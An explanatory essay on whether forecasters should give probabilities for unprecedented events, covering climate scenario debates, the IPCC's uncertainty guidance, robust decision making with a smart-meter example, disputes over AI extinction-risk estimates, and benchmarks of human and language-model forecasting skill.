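Flat fees appear in the bottom row even if nobody has thought of them as a threat. When the investor asked what might end the product, the AI listed the usual causes. A scenario planner asks what the business depends on and then pushes each answer to its extreme, which is a good way to find possibilities that a list of causes leaves out. But this is easy to say in hindsight. A board that had chosen chip prices and safety rules as its two uncertainties would have produced four scenarios in which every customer still paid per unit.

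According to Scoblic and Tetlock, planners leave out probabilities because they think there are so many possible futures that people can judge only whether a story is plausible. Another reason is that a detailed story about the next thirty years will almost certainly be wrong in some detail, so its probability is close to zero. A planner who gives it 30% must mean that something like the story will happen, and then has to say how close the match has to be. Probabilities could also defeat the purpose of the exercise, because if one of the four scenarios were given 70%, a busy board would probably plan for that one and skip the others.

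### Whether scenarios improve decisions

Admirers credit Wack's work with preparing Shell for two oil shocks in the 1970s. This is weak evidence, because nobody knows what Shell would have done without the scenarios, and companies whose scenarios didn't help have little reason to talk about them. Scoblic and Tetlock report that forecasters complain that the method lacks consistent evidence of its benefits. Tetlock has spent decades running forecasting tournaments, so he isn't a neutral judge of a rival method. The complaint still looks fair, because four stories without probabilities can't be given a Brier score, as a forecast of 0.8 can, and they are wrong only if something happens that resembles none of them.

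There is better evidence that stories can mislead people. Adding detail to a story makes it less probable, yet often makes it more convincing. For example, people may judge a war with China that starts with a clash in the Taiwan Strait to be more likely than a war with China that starts for any reason, which cannot be right because the second includes the first. Psychologists have also found that people who have imagined a scenario consider it more likely and are quicker to see signs of it. So planners who give scenarios without probabilities may still change how likely their readers think those scenarios are.

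A wide set of scenarios can also be hard to use. In 2020 RAND published four futures for China in 2050, in which the country is triumphant, ascendant, stagnant or imploding. Scoblic and Tetlock ask how anyone could build a policy on a set that includes rise, fall and everything in between. Some policies may make sense in all four futures, but many expensive ones make sense in only one or two, and governments have to decide whether to pay for them.

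### The dispute over emissions scenarios

Climate scientists have argued about this for 25 years. In its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (2000), the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. They followed four storylines, built from two uncertainties much as in the meter table: whether the world would globalise or split into regions, and whether people would put economic growth or social and environmental goals first. The report gave no probabilities, and said that there was no "best-guess" scenario and that readers should not treat any scenario as an average.

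The report gave no probabilities partly because emissions depend on population, technology and politics, which nobody understands well enough to predict. It also said that "completeness uncertainties", meaning everything a model omits because people lack the knowledge to include it, are impossible in principle to quantify. This is close to unawareness. But leaving out probabilities doesn't make a list of possibilities more complete. The report excluded outlying "surprise" and "disaster" scenarios, so a reader who prepared for all 40 of its scenarios would still not have prepared for those.

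In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (*Nature*, May 2001), the climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected to scenarios without probabilities. He argued that people have to assess how likely warming is before they can fight it. If experts gave no probabilities, policymakers would make up their own, though they were less well equipped to do so. A year later, he argued that telling a government a meteorite could destroy the Earth is useless without saying how likely that is, an example that Ho, Budescu and colleagues repeat in *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely* (2019).

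Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who helped write the scenarios, replied in July. *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001) urged researchers to study all the potential outcomes rather than guess which is most likely. They argued mainly that human choices aren't random variables. A physicist can treat the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide as a fixed quantity that nobody has measured precisely, but future emissions depend on decisions that people have yet to make, partly in response to the scenarios themselves. Defenders of the scenarios also thought that assigning subjective probabilities in a state of ignorance would replace real uncertainty with spurious expert opinion, according to *Conditional probabilistic estimates of 21st century greenhouse gas emissions* (van Vuuren, de Vries and colleagues, 2008).

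Fifteen days after the reply appeared, two other climate scientists, Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper, published a probability distribution for global warming. They needed probabilities for emissions, so they treated 35 of the IPCC's scenarios as equally likely. Schneider had predicted eleven weeks earlier that readers would do this, and these readers were experts.

Even equal weights depend on how the scenarios are counted. One of the four storylines, a globalised world with fast economic growth, came in three variants with different energy technologies. Counting storylines gives that world a probability of 1/4. Counting each variant separately makes six groups and gives it 1/2. The number of variants wasn't meant to be read as a probability, so there was no reason to make it match one.

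Schneider was right about what readers would do, and this is the best argument against withholding probabilities, but it doesn't mean the experts had good ones to give. On the point about human choice, he replied that scientists often have to estimate probabilities nobody can measure for natural systems too. That answers the objection that such estimates are illegitimate, but not the problem that publishing a forecast of a choice can change the choice.

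Ho and colleagues later asked experts to compare pairs of emission ranges for 2100, such as 60 to 90 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year against more than 120 billion, and say how much likelier one was than the other. They worked out each person's probabilities from the answers. The experts didn't consider all the ranges equally likely. When they assumed only mild climate policies, 3 of the 66 had a middle estimate in the range of the highest-emission storyline, and nobody had one above it. But they disagreed widely, and in the largest of the three studies the middle half of their estimates spanned 37 billion tonnes, almost as much as the world emits now. Most were confident in their own answers and expected other experts to disagree with them. Some people didn't fill in the survey because they objected to giving scenarios probabilities, so the results describe only experts who were willing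 to answer.

As a compromise, Van Vuuren and colleagues assigned probabilities to quantities within each storyline, such as the growth rate in a world that globalises quickly, but not to the storylines themselves. They ran an energy model 750 times with values drawn from those distributions. Without climate policy, total emissions this century ranged from 800 to 2,500 billion tonnes of carbon across the storylines. The result for each storyline is a conditional forecast, like "if one of these three ends the product, there is a 60% chance that it will be the rival". This separates what the model can estimate from its assumptions, but readers still have to decide for themselves which storyline to prepare for.

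### EDHEC's probabilities

Researchers at the EDHEC Climate Institute, part of a French business school, think investors can't work with conditional forecasts alone. An asset's value is the probability-weighted average of its future payments, so a scenario without a probability can't affect the price. Users of ordinary financial scenarios can estimate probabilities from decades of market data, but no such record exists for a much hotter world. *How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios* (Rebonato, Melin and Zhang, 2025) therefore proposes two ways of estimating them.

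The first is indirect elicitation, which infers probabilities from opinions that economists gave for another purpose. Economists estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the damage done by one more tonne of emissions, and each estimate implies the carbon tax they would recommend. Rebonato and colleagues started from 5,905 such estimates in 207 papers. The highest was about $110 million a tonne, which would imply a tax far larger than the world economy. They gave less weight to estimates implying taxes above a realistic limit, such as world healthcare spending, and no weight to those implying taxes above world income.

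The average was then about $157 a tonne of carbon. Governments charge much less, currently between $20 and $40 when averaged over all the world's emissions. Rebonato and colleagues allowed for carbon markets covering more emissions in future and mainly used $50 to $70. They shifted the economists' distribution down until its average fell in that range, keeping as much of its shape as they could. They then used an economic model to work out how fast emissions would be cut at each carbon price. Finally, they ran a model of the climate and the economy at twenty speeds, spaced so that each had the same probability, and combined the results.

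The second method ignores the economists' opinions. It uses the principle of maximum entropy, which picks the distribution that assumes the least beyond a few stated facts. For a die, if all we know is that it has six sides, the principle gives each side 1/6. If we also know that its average score is 4.5, it tilts the probabilities towards the high numbers, but no more than it has to. For a distribution φ(x), the entropy is

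H = −∫ φ(x) ln φ(x) dx

Rebonato and colleagues maximise the entropy H, requiring the carbon price to lie between zero and an upper limit and its average to equal the price observed today. The resulting distribution has the form φ(x) = K exp(−λx), so the probability falls steadily as the price rises. The chance of a price above the economists' $157 is about 11% if the average is $70 and about 4% if it is $50.

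Both methods find that warming in 2100 is very unlikely to be limited to 1.5°C. The 2025 report gives the chance of more than 3°C as 35 to 40% in one place and at least 40% in another, with a middle estimate between 2.75°C and 3°C. The journal version, *Climate scenarios with probabilities via maximum entropy and indirect elicitation* (2026), gives a 35 to 40% chance and a middle estimate of 2.8 to 2.9°C.

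The close agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence of robust results than Rebonato and colleagues suggest, because both methods use the same average carbon price, limits and climate model, and differ only in the shape of one distribution. Their most important shared assumption is that today's carbon price indicates how strict policy will be, on average, for the rest of the century. This is a bet about human choices, though a reasonable one, since governments have ignored economists' advice on carbon for about forty years. Rebonato and colleagues acknowledge that their forecast could be self-refuting if it frightened governments into acting, which was part of Grübler and Nakicenovic's objection.

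An invention could also invalidate the forecast. Ho and colleagues imagine a technology that uses carbon dioxide and for which the air is the cheapest source. Emissions could then fall below zero without strict policies, and we could no longer infer much about emissions from carbon prices.

EDHEC's method gives stranger results with scenarios that someone else has written. Rebonato and colleagues applied it to seven scenarios from the consulting firm Oxford Economics. They looked for the probabilities that would best reproduce their own model's averages for growth, emissions and temperature, and how these vary together. "Climate Catastrophe", in which emissions keep rising until at least 2050, got 57.5%. "Climate Distress" got 35%, "Baseline" got 5%, and the four scenarios with fast emissions cuts got a combined 2.5%.

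According to the report, the figures are so lopsided because the probabilities of the seven scenarios had to add up to 1 and no scenario described a moderate climate policy. Adding one would take probability away from the two worst scenarios. So 57.5% is a weight that makes a short list approximate a fuller model, and an investor who read it as the chance of a catastrophe would be badly misled. The AI's 0.6 for the cheaper rival has the same defect.

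The figure of 35 to 40% is more useful, as long as it is stated with its condition. If climate policy stays about as far behind the economists' advice as it is now, there is a substantial chance of more than 3°C of warming. Schneider could use this estimate to argue for action, and Grübler and Nakicenovic could accept it without agreeing that anyone knows how likely the condition is.

### A written rule for declining

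The IPCC has a procedure for deciding when to give a number. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out two scales. Confidence measures how far to trust a finding. It runs from "very low" to "very high" and depends on how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. Likelihood measures how probable an outcome is, so that "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. What authors may report depends on what they know:

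| What the authors know | What they should report |
|---|---|
| The process is poorly understood, or nobody can measure it | No number and no confidence level. Describe the evidence and agreement, what drives the outcome, and what would push it either way |
| The direction of a change, or its rough size | A confidence level where possible |
| A range | A likelihood for the range where possible, otherwise only a confidence level |
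| The probability of an event | A likelihood, provided that confidence is high or very high |
| A full probability distribution | The distribution, provided that confidence is high or very high |

An AI following the top row would decline to give a probability, but it would say much more than "we don't know". In answer to the investor's question, it would say that there is little evidence about how such products end and little agreement about which products are comparable. It would also name what the meter depends on, such as bills that rise with use, and describe what would make each of these fail.

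The IPCC note also says that "about as likely as not" (33 to 66%) should never express a lack of knowledge. Scott Alexander's advice to say 50% when one knows nothing about a subject breaks this rule. The IPCC's rule seems better for a published report, because a reader who sees "about as likely as not" can't ask whether it came from a thousand model runs or from none.

The worst outcomes often have the least evidence, so a rule like this could leave them without numbers and make them easy to ignore. Mastrandrea and colleagues partly guard against this by asking authors to discuss unlikely outcomes with severe consequences, in numbers if possible and otherwise in words.

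The rule also depends on how well authors judge their own confidence. *Confident, likely, or both?*, a study of three later IPCC reports, mentions criticism that authors applied the framework inconsistently and that the distinctions between its scales are unclear. An AI that had to judge its own confidence before giving a number would face the same difficulty, and would probably have less practice at explaining its judgement.

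The 2010 guidance still seems to be in force. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book about the IPCC, describes much the same language as current. The IPCC (2026) has invited experts to review the first draft of the physical science volume of its seventh assessment, but it doesn't appear to have published a replacement for the guidance.

### Looking for failure first

Mastrandrea and colleagues add that information can be valuable if it supports decisions that work in a wide range of futures. They cite Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND, who developed a method called robust decision making. Analysts using this method start with a plan and look for the conditions under which it fails, whereas in an ordinary analysis they would first estimate how likely each future is and then pick the best plan. They run the plan through a computer model thousands of times with different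 assumptions and look for what the runs that went badly have in common. They then try to improve the plan or find another that does better under those conditions. They consider probabilities only at the end, when they know which ones matter.

For the meter, the model might vary chip costs, rivals' prices and the share of a household's bill that depends on how much electricity it uses. Most of the runs where this share is small would probably be bad ones. "Bills hardly depend on use" is a more general description than "flat fees", because it also covers landlords who include electricity in the rent, governments that pay people's bills, and causes nobody at the company has thought of. The method is attractive for off-model events mainly because a planner may be able to describe how a plan would fail without knowing what would cause it. But the model has to include the right quantity, and an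 analyst who assumed that households pay by use would never have varied this share.

Suppose the board can either expand production or adapt the meter so that it also warns of faulty appliances, a feature households would want no matter how they pay. The table gives each plan's profit in millions of dollars. Regret is the best profit available in a given future minus the plan's profit in that future.

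| Future | Profit if it expands | Profit if it adapts | Regret if it expands | Regret if it adapts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little changes | 10 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Cheaper rival | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Flat fees | −6 | 2 | 8 | 0 |

Expanding is better in two of the three futures, but its worst regret is 8, against 3 for adapting. A cautious board might adapt for that reason alone. But worst regret can be a poor guide because it depends on which other plans are considered. Suppose there is a reckless third plan that would make $16 million if little changes and lose $10 million otherwise. In the first row, the regret from expanding rises to 6 and the regret from adapting rises to 9. Expanding now has the smallest worst regret of the three, although neither of the original plans has changed.

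A board that knows roughly how likely flat fees are can compare expected regrets instead, which gives the same choice as comparing expected profits. Let f be the probability of flat fees, s the probability that little changes and r the probability of a cheaper rival. The expected regret is 8f for expanding and 3s + r for adapting, so the board should adapt if 8f is larger than 3s + r.

If a cheaper rival and little change are equally likely, each has a probability of (1 − f)/2. The plans are then equally good when 8f = 2(1 − f), so the choice changes at f = 0.2. If the rival has all the remaining probability, the threshold is 1/9, or about 11%. If little change has all of it, the threshold is 3/11, or about 27%. The reckless plan doesn't affect these thresholds, because it adds the same amount to both regrets.

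The board therefore doesn't need a probability for flat fees, only a judgement about whether that probability is above or below the threshold. Whatever the chance of a rival, the board should expand if the probability of flat fees is below 11% and adapt if it is above 27%. Someone who guessed 3% could be wrong by a factor of three and still give the right advice. A range of 30% to 60% would also be enough to decide, but a range of 10% to 80% would not.

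The threshold can still hold when the list is incomplete. An unlisted cause that would hurt both plans equally, such as a safety recall that would cost the company the same under either, doesn't affect the comparison, however likely it is. The choice then depends on how likely the three futures are relative to one another. If a rival and little changing are equally likely, the board should adapt once flat fees are more than half as likely as either. An AI that can't put a probability on "something else" may still be able to judge that ratio. An unlisted cause that would ruin only one of the plans remains a problem. And when nobody can say which side of the threshold a probability lies on, the board knows what it needs to find out but can't yet use the method to choose a plan.

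### Joining scenarios to forecasts

Scoblic and Tetlock want to combine scenarios with probabilities. Forecasters need questions that pass the clairvoyance test, which means that someone who could see the future could answer them without asking what they mean. "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes, but "Will I fall in love?" doesn't. Good forecasters do well on questions that pass. In a US government tournament, Tetlock's best teams scored 30% better than intelligence analysts with access to classified information. But even the best forecasters approach random guessing when they look three to five years ahead, and the questions that governments care about most, such as how far China will threaten American interests, don't pass the test.

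Their solution is to write the long-term scenarios first and then look for early signs of which one is coming. For "Triumphant China" in 2050, they suggest asking whether China will take control of a particular island in the South China Sea by the end of 2020, whether its economy will grow by more than 10% in 2023, and when its state television network will have more viewers in Africa than Voice of America. No single answer would show much, but if the probabilities for most of the questions rise together, the scenario deserves more attention. Forecasts can also give a warning before anything happens. If the chance of China taking the island rises from 10% to 20%, the US Navy can respond.

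*Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by Anca Agachi and Miriam Pasternak Jørgensen of RAND and Molly Hickman of the forecasting site Metaculus, sets out a routine for linking scenarios to forecasting questions. A team breaks each scenario into the forces behind it and the signals each force would produce, then writes forecasting questions about the signals that would be most useful to know. If a question resolves unexpectedly or against one of the team's main assumptions, the team reconsiders the scenarios. That step is important for events outside the model, because an outcome that fits none of the scenarios may be the first sign that one is missing.

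An AI could answer the investor in this form. It would decline to say what will end the meter in the next four years and give its reasons. It would describe the four worlds, give the board the threshold for changing its plan, and add questions that it can forecast, with illustrative figures such as these:

| Question | Probability now | What a yes would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Will any electricity company with over a million customers offer a flat monthly fee within a year? | 15% | Flat fees are coming |
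| Will another firm sell a similar meter at under half the price within a year? | 35% | A cheaper rival has arrived |
| Will fewer than half of the meter's owners open its app in the twelfth month from now? | 20% | Households care less about their use, whatever the reason |

The last question covers causes that nobody has listed. If people stop opening the app and no company has changed its prices, the board will know that something is wrong before it knows the cause.

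To use these answers, the board also needs to know how strongly each sign supports its scenario. Suppose the probability that one company offers a flat fee is 0.9 if flat fees are about to become general, and 0.1 in either of the other futures. A yes answer then makes general flat fees nine times as likely as before, relative to each alternative. A board that had thought them a tenth as likely as either alternative would now think them nine tenths as likely. That ratio is well above one half, so the board should switch from expanding to adapting.

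The 0.9 and 0.1 are estimates too, and the AI should say where they came from. They are easier to defend than a probability for the whole scenario, because a general change in how people pay for electricity would probably begin with one company trying it, and other industries have made similar changes. The app question is harder to interpret, because it has the same likelihood problem as the catch-all. The board can treat a fall in app use as a reason to revisit its list of uncertainties, but can't use it to calculate how likely the meter is to fail.

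## Whether numbers for unprecedented events carry information

An AI can always give a probability such as 15%, but the number helps the board only if it is better than the one the board would have used otherwise. People who want a number for every event think that numbers for unprecedented events can meet that standard, but many who would sometimes withhold one doubt it.

The figure a reader would use without the forecaster is the default. It might be a base rate from old records, a market price, the assumption that nothing will change or, when there is nothing else to go on, 50%. A forecaster's numbers carry information if they beat the default over many events. A common measure is

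skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ default's Brier score)

Skill is 1 for a perfect forecaster and 0 for one who only matches the default. If it is negative, the reader would have done better without the forecasts.

A forecaster with more skill can be worse calibrated. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals and ask of each one whether he will become Pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the others. The second forecaster is worse calibrated, because one in five of the 10% forecasts came true. But the second forecaster's average Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.0085, against 0.0099 for the first, which is a skill of about 0.14.

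### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

The best-known case against such numbers concerns the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that these estimates are far too unreliable for public policy. They largely agree with Scott Alexander that unique events can have probabilities in principle, and they don't mind companies or researchers using such forecasts. But they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom because of a number owes those people an explanation of where the number came from. They think a forecaster could try to base that explanation on past cases, a theory or personal judgement.

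Car insurers estimate risk from past cases. Their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they count as similar, which is accurate enough for their purposes. For extinction from AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, but none of these bears on whether anyone can build a superintelligent AI or would lose control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that events differ in how closely they resemble past cases. Greece's possible exit from the eurozone in 2015 had no exact precedent either, but Philip Tetlock has pointed out that forecasters could compare it with failed negotiations or forced changes of currency.

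A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to end civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from the relationship between size and frequency. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. There is no comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond to it.

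That leaves judgement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) spent months trying to persuade one another. These were their estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
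| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons people gave and found mostly speculation, for example that an AI might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold. They argue that forecasters with so little evidence will mostly report the opinions they already held. The wide spread of figures shows that many of these people must be badly wrong, which is a strong argument against relying on any one figure. A government could still learn from the table that informed people don't agree the risk is negligible.

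Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster who can't explain a number can't justify it with a good record on a different kind of event. In their example, nobody should believe someone who has called many elections correctly and then announces that aliens will land within a year, because skill at elections is no evidence of skill at predicting aliens. They also argue that no realistic record could show who is good at judging very small probabilities.

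### What a good record shows about rare events

Narayanan and Kapoor compare two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it exactly, while the other does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each forecaster would have to make about a trillion forecasts for a 95% chance that the exact one has the better Brier score. With the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, each would need about a hundred million.

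The totals are this large partly because the two forecasters face different events, so luck in the questions outweighs the small difference in skill. If both forecast the same events, most of that luck cancels out, and between 100,000 and 150,000 questions would be enough under either score. No person will answer that many, and although a language model could, somebody would still have to write the questions and wait for the outcomes.

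Suppose an AI gives a probability of one in a million to each of 100 unrelated events, and none of them happens. If the true probability is one in a million, the chance that none happens is 99.99%. If it is one in a thousand, the chance is still 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. The record is therefore almost no evidence that the AI's figure is more accurate than one in a thousand, which is a thousand times higher.

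To rule out a true probability p at the usual 95% level, we need about 3/p cases in a row in which the event doesn't happen, because (1 − p)ⁿ falls to 0.05 when n is about 3/p. That means about 3,000 cases to rule out one in a thousand, and 300,000 to rule out one in a hundred thousand. Ten thousand well-calibrated forecasts at 30% or 60% don't count toward these totals, and they help only if the skill behind them carries over to tiny probabilities.

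It doesn't seem to carry over in people. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment in which 66 people judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right.

| Odds given | Correct if well calibrated | Actually correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 53% |
| 3 to 1 | 75% | 71% |
| 100 to 1 | 99% | 73% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% | 81% |
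| 1,000,000 to 1 | almost 100% | 90% |

These people look well calibrated in the first two rows, but when they gave odds of a million to one, they were wrong one time in ten. A second group had a 20-minute lesson on odds and calibration first, and was still wrong about one time in 25 at those odds. These were questions of fact, not forecasts, but they should have been easier because the answers were knowable.

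Average scores also give forecasters little reason to get small probabilities right. Saying 1% when the truth is one in a million adds about 0.0001 to a forecaster's expected Brier score, where lower is better. A hundred such errors add only about as much as saying 50% once when the truth is 60%. Paleka and colleagues give an example with 50 questions that are coin tosses and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin tosses averages about 0.125. Another who knows nothing about the rare events but lowers their score on the coin tosses from 0.25 to 0.15 averages about 0.1 and ranks higher.

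The logarithmic score penalizes the opposite error severely, with an infinite penalty for giving 0 to something that happens. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that unsure forecasters have a reason to report the high end of their range, which may inflate estimates of extinction risk. This seems only partly right. A forecaster who thinks one in a million and one in a hundred are equally plausible should report the average, about 0.5%. That is close to the high end, but an insurer would need the same figure to set a fair premium.

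### Replies

Defenders of forecasting reply that people who refuse to give numbers still make claims about how likely things are, but in a form that is harder to check. Narayanan and Kapoor have made such a claim themselves. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%, they commented that this was about a thousand times too high for an optimist. Their comment makes sense only if a 15% chance of doom means something different from a 0.015% chance.

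Numbers can also reveal that an opinion is inconsistent. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million but would raise that to one in a thousand if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the US power grid. They also give such an attack a 1% chance. The possibility of an attack alone then contributes 1% of one in a thousand, or one in 100,000, which is ten times their total. Someone who had said "negligible" might never have noticed the inconsistency. The check works even though nobody will score a forecast of extinction, but it shows only that at least one of the three figures is wrong.

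Another reply is that a crowd's probability can be useful because it changes over time. On Metaculus, the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. Newspaper readers in those weeks could find confident articles saying that Russia would not invade, so the crowd's forecast was probably better than what they would otherwise have believed. But wars have many precedents, and this one began within three months of the question, so the example is good evidence for the value of forecasting named events that will soon be settled, but weak evidence for forecasting anything else.

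Distrusting the numbers isn't a reason for inaction either. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and a reader commented beneath the essay that uncertainty applies in both directions. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader asked why those policies shouldn't also have to do good if the risk is high. This seems right, and it would have governments compare policies across the whole range of estimates, roughly as robust decision making does.

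Another comment raised a problem that better forecasting wouldn't solve. To choose a policy, a government needs to know how much the policy would change the risk. For an asteroid, it can estimate what the risk would be if nobody acted. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as a normal part of building products. A single probability of extinction includes a usually unstated guess about these efforts.

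### What people give to "all other problems"

Extinction from AI is a named possibility. Slovic and colleagues describe the most direct evidence on causes that nobody has listed, an experiment about cars that won't start that Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein published in 1978. The experiment used a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. The full tree had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of the six named branches removed. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

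People who noticed that branches were missing should have moved those branches' share to "all other problems". Those who saw the full tree gave 19.5% to the starting system, 14.4% to the ignition, 5.1% to mischief such as vandalism and 7.8% to "all other problems". With the first three branches removed, "all other problems" should have received the sum of all four, 46.8%.

| Group | Given to "all other problems" | Share implied by the full tree |
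|---|---|---|
| Saw a tree without starting system, ignition and mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Saw a tree without battery, fuel and engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics, tree without starting system, ignition and mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The instructions had warned everyone that the branches probably didn't cover all the possibilities. The mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience and certainly knew about ignition systems, did somewhat better than the public but still gave the missing causes less than half the probability they should have. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but didn't adjust fully.

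The figures for "all other problems" rose when branches disappeared, so they carried some information. But someone who knew nothing and gave each of the four lines in a shortened tree 25% would have been closer to the implied share in all three rows. This comparison is limited because the implied shares are other people's opinions, not counts of real breakdowns. People may also have reasonably assumed that whoever drew the tree had included the main causes, and an investor reading an AI's list of three causes is likely to assume the same.

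In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged starting failures of any kind to be less likely. A short list can therefore make the product look safer and each listed cause look more important.

### Events that experts thought unlikely

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores 169 experts and superforecasters on the 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions that had resolved. The largest surprises were about AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school pupils. Superforecasters had given that a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%. Across this question and three on AI benchmark scores, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened and experts 24.6%.

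On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' 2.3% has a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% has 0.84, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. This doesn't show that 50% was the better forecast in 2022, since events that a good forecaster puts at 2.3% do sometimes happen. The four results also aren't really four separate mistakes, because they all depended on how fast AI improved. But they count against Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that anyone who used these estimates at all should prefer the superforecasters', because the experts were less wrong about AI progress.

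Forecasters also overestimated progress in climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Raising every probability of change would have made the AI forecasts more accurate but the climate technology forecasts less so.

Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. Individually, though, they failed to beat two simple defaults, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change default and no evidence that it beat the trend default.

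The defaults did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Predicting "no change" will usually score well on such questions, but the investor would never have learned from it that fees might stay flat. Beating it on average is therefore a demanding test of general skill, but it doesn't show much about whether a forecaster can foresee surprises. Accuracy on the resolved questions also had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risks, so a government can't yet use these records to decide whose extinction estimate to believe. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

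### Language models against a default

Language models have nearly caught up with the best human forecasters on some tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, an earlier update to its benchmark ForecastBench, reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters. By July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* found that on Metaculus, where models and people compete on a common scale, AI was close to the crowd's forecast in May 2026 but still well behind the professionals.

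An AI that forecasts as well as skilled people may still do no better than the number a reader would use by default, such as a market price or a base rate. Many ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and the forecasters can see the market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) counted 527 forecasters on the benchmark by August 2026, and 442 of those with enough resolved market questions had scored worse than the price. None, including the superforecasters' median, had reliably beaten it. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026), four leading models forecast all 104 matches before they were played. The models chose the same favourite in 92% of matches, and none had a better Brier score than the betting market. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a 2025 test on 300 questions from the exchange Kalshi,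 in which leading models were overconfident and mostly did worse than the base rate.

A reader who can see a market price therefore gains little from adding a model's probability. But markets exist only for events that someone has listed. The meter has no market price, and a model might easily be more accurate than the investor's own guess.

How well a model forecasts depends on the subject. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) tested four models on 150 questions from the first half of 2025, with and without news articles published before each question opened. In the table of GPT-5's results, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right.

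| Subject | Brier score, no news | Brier score, with news | Calibration error, no news | Calibration error, with news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Politics | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Entertainment | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Technology | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Finance | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Sports | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

Saying 50% every time scores 0.25, so GPT-5 without news did worse than that on finance and sports. The good result on geopolitics may not show much skill, because if 15% of those questions resolved "yes", saying 15% every time would have scored 0.13.

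News articles sometimes made forecasts worse. One model correctly predicted whether applications to MATS, an academic programme, would open in March when it had no articles to read. When given articles, it confused MATS with the Mid-America Trucking Show and got the answer wrong.

There were only 25 questions per subject, and some of the scores look faulty. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly but scored 0.40. A forecaster who is right that often, and puts at least 50% on each answer, can't score worse than 0.34. The model probably reported its confidence in its answer, which was then scored as the probability of "yes". The same error may partly affect the other models' scores.

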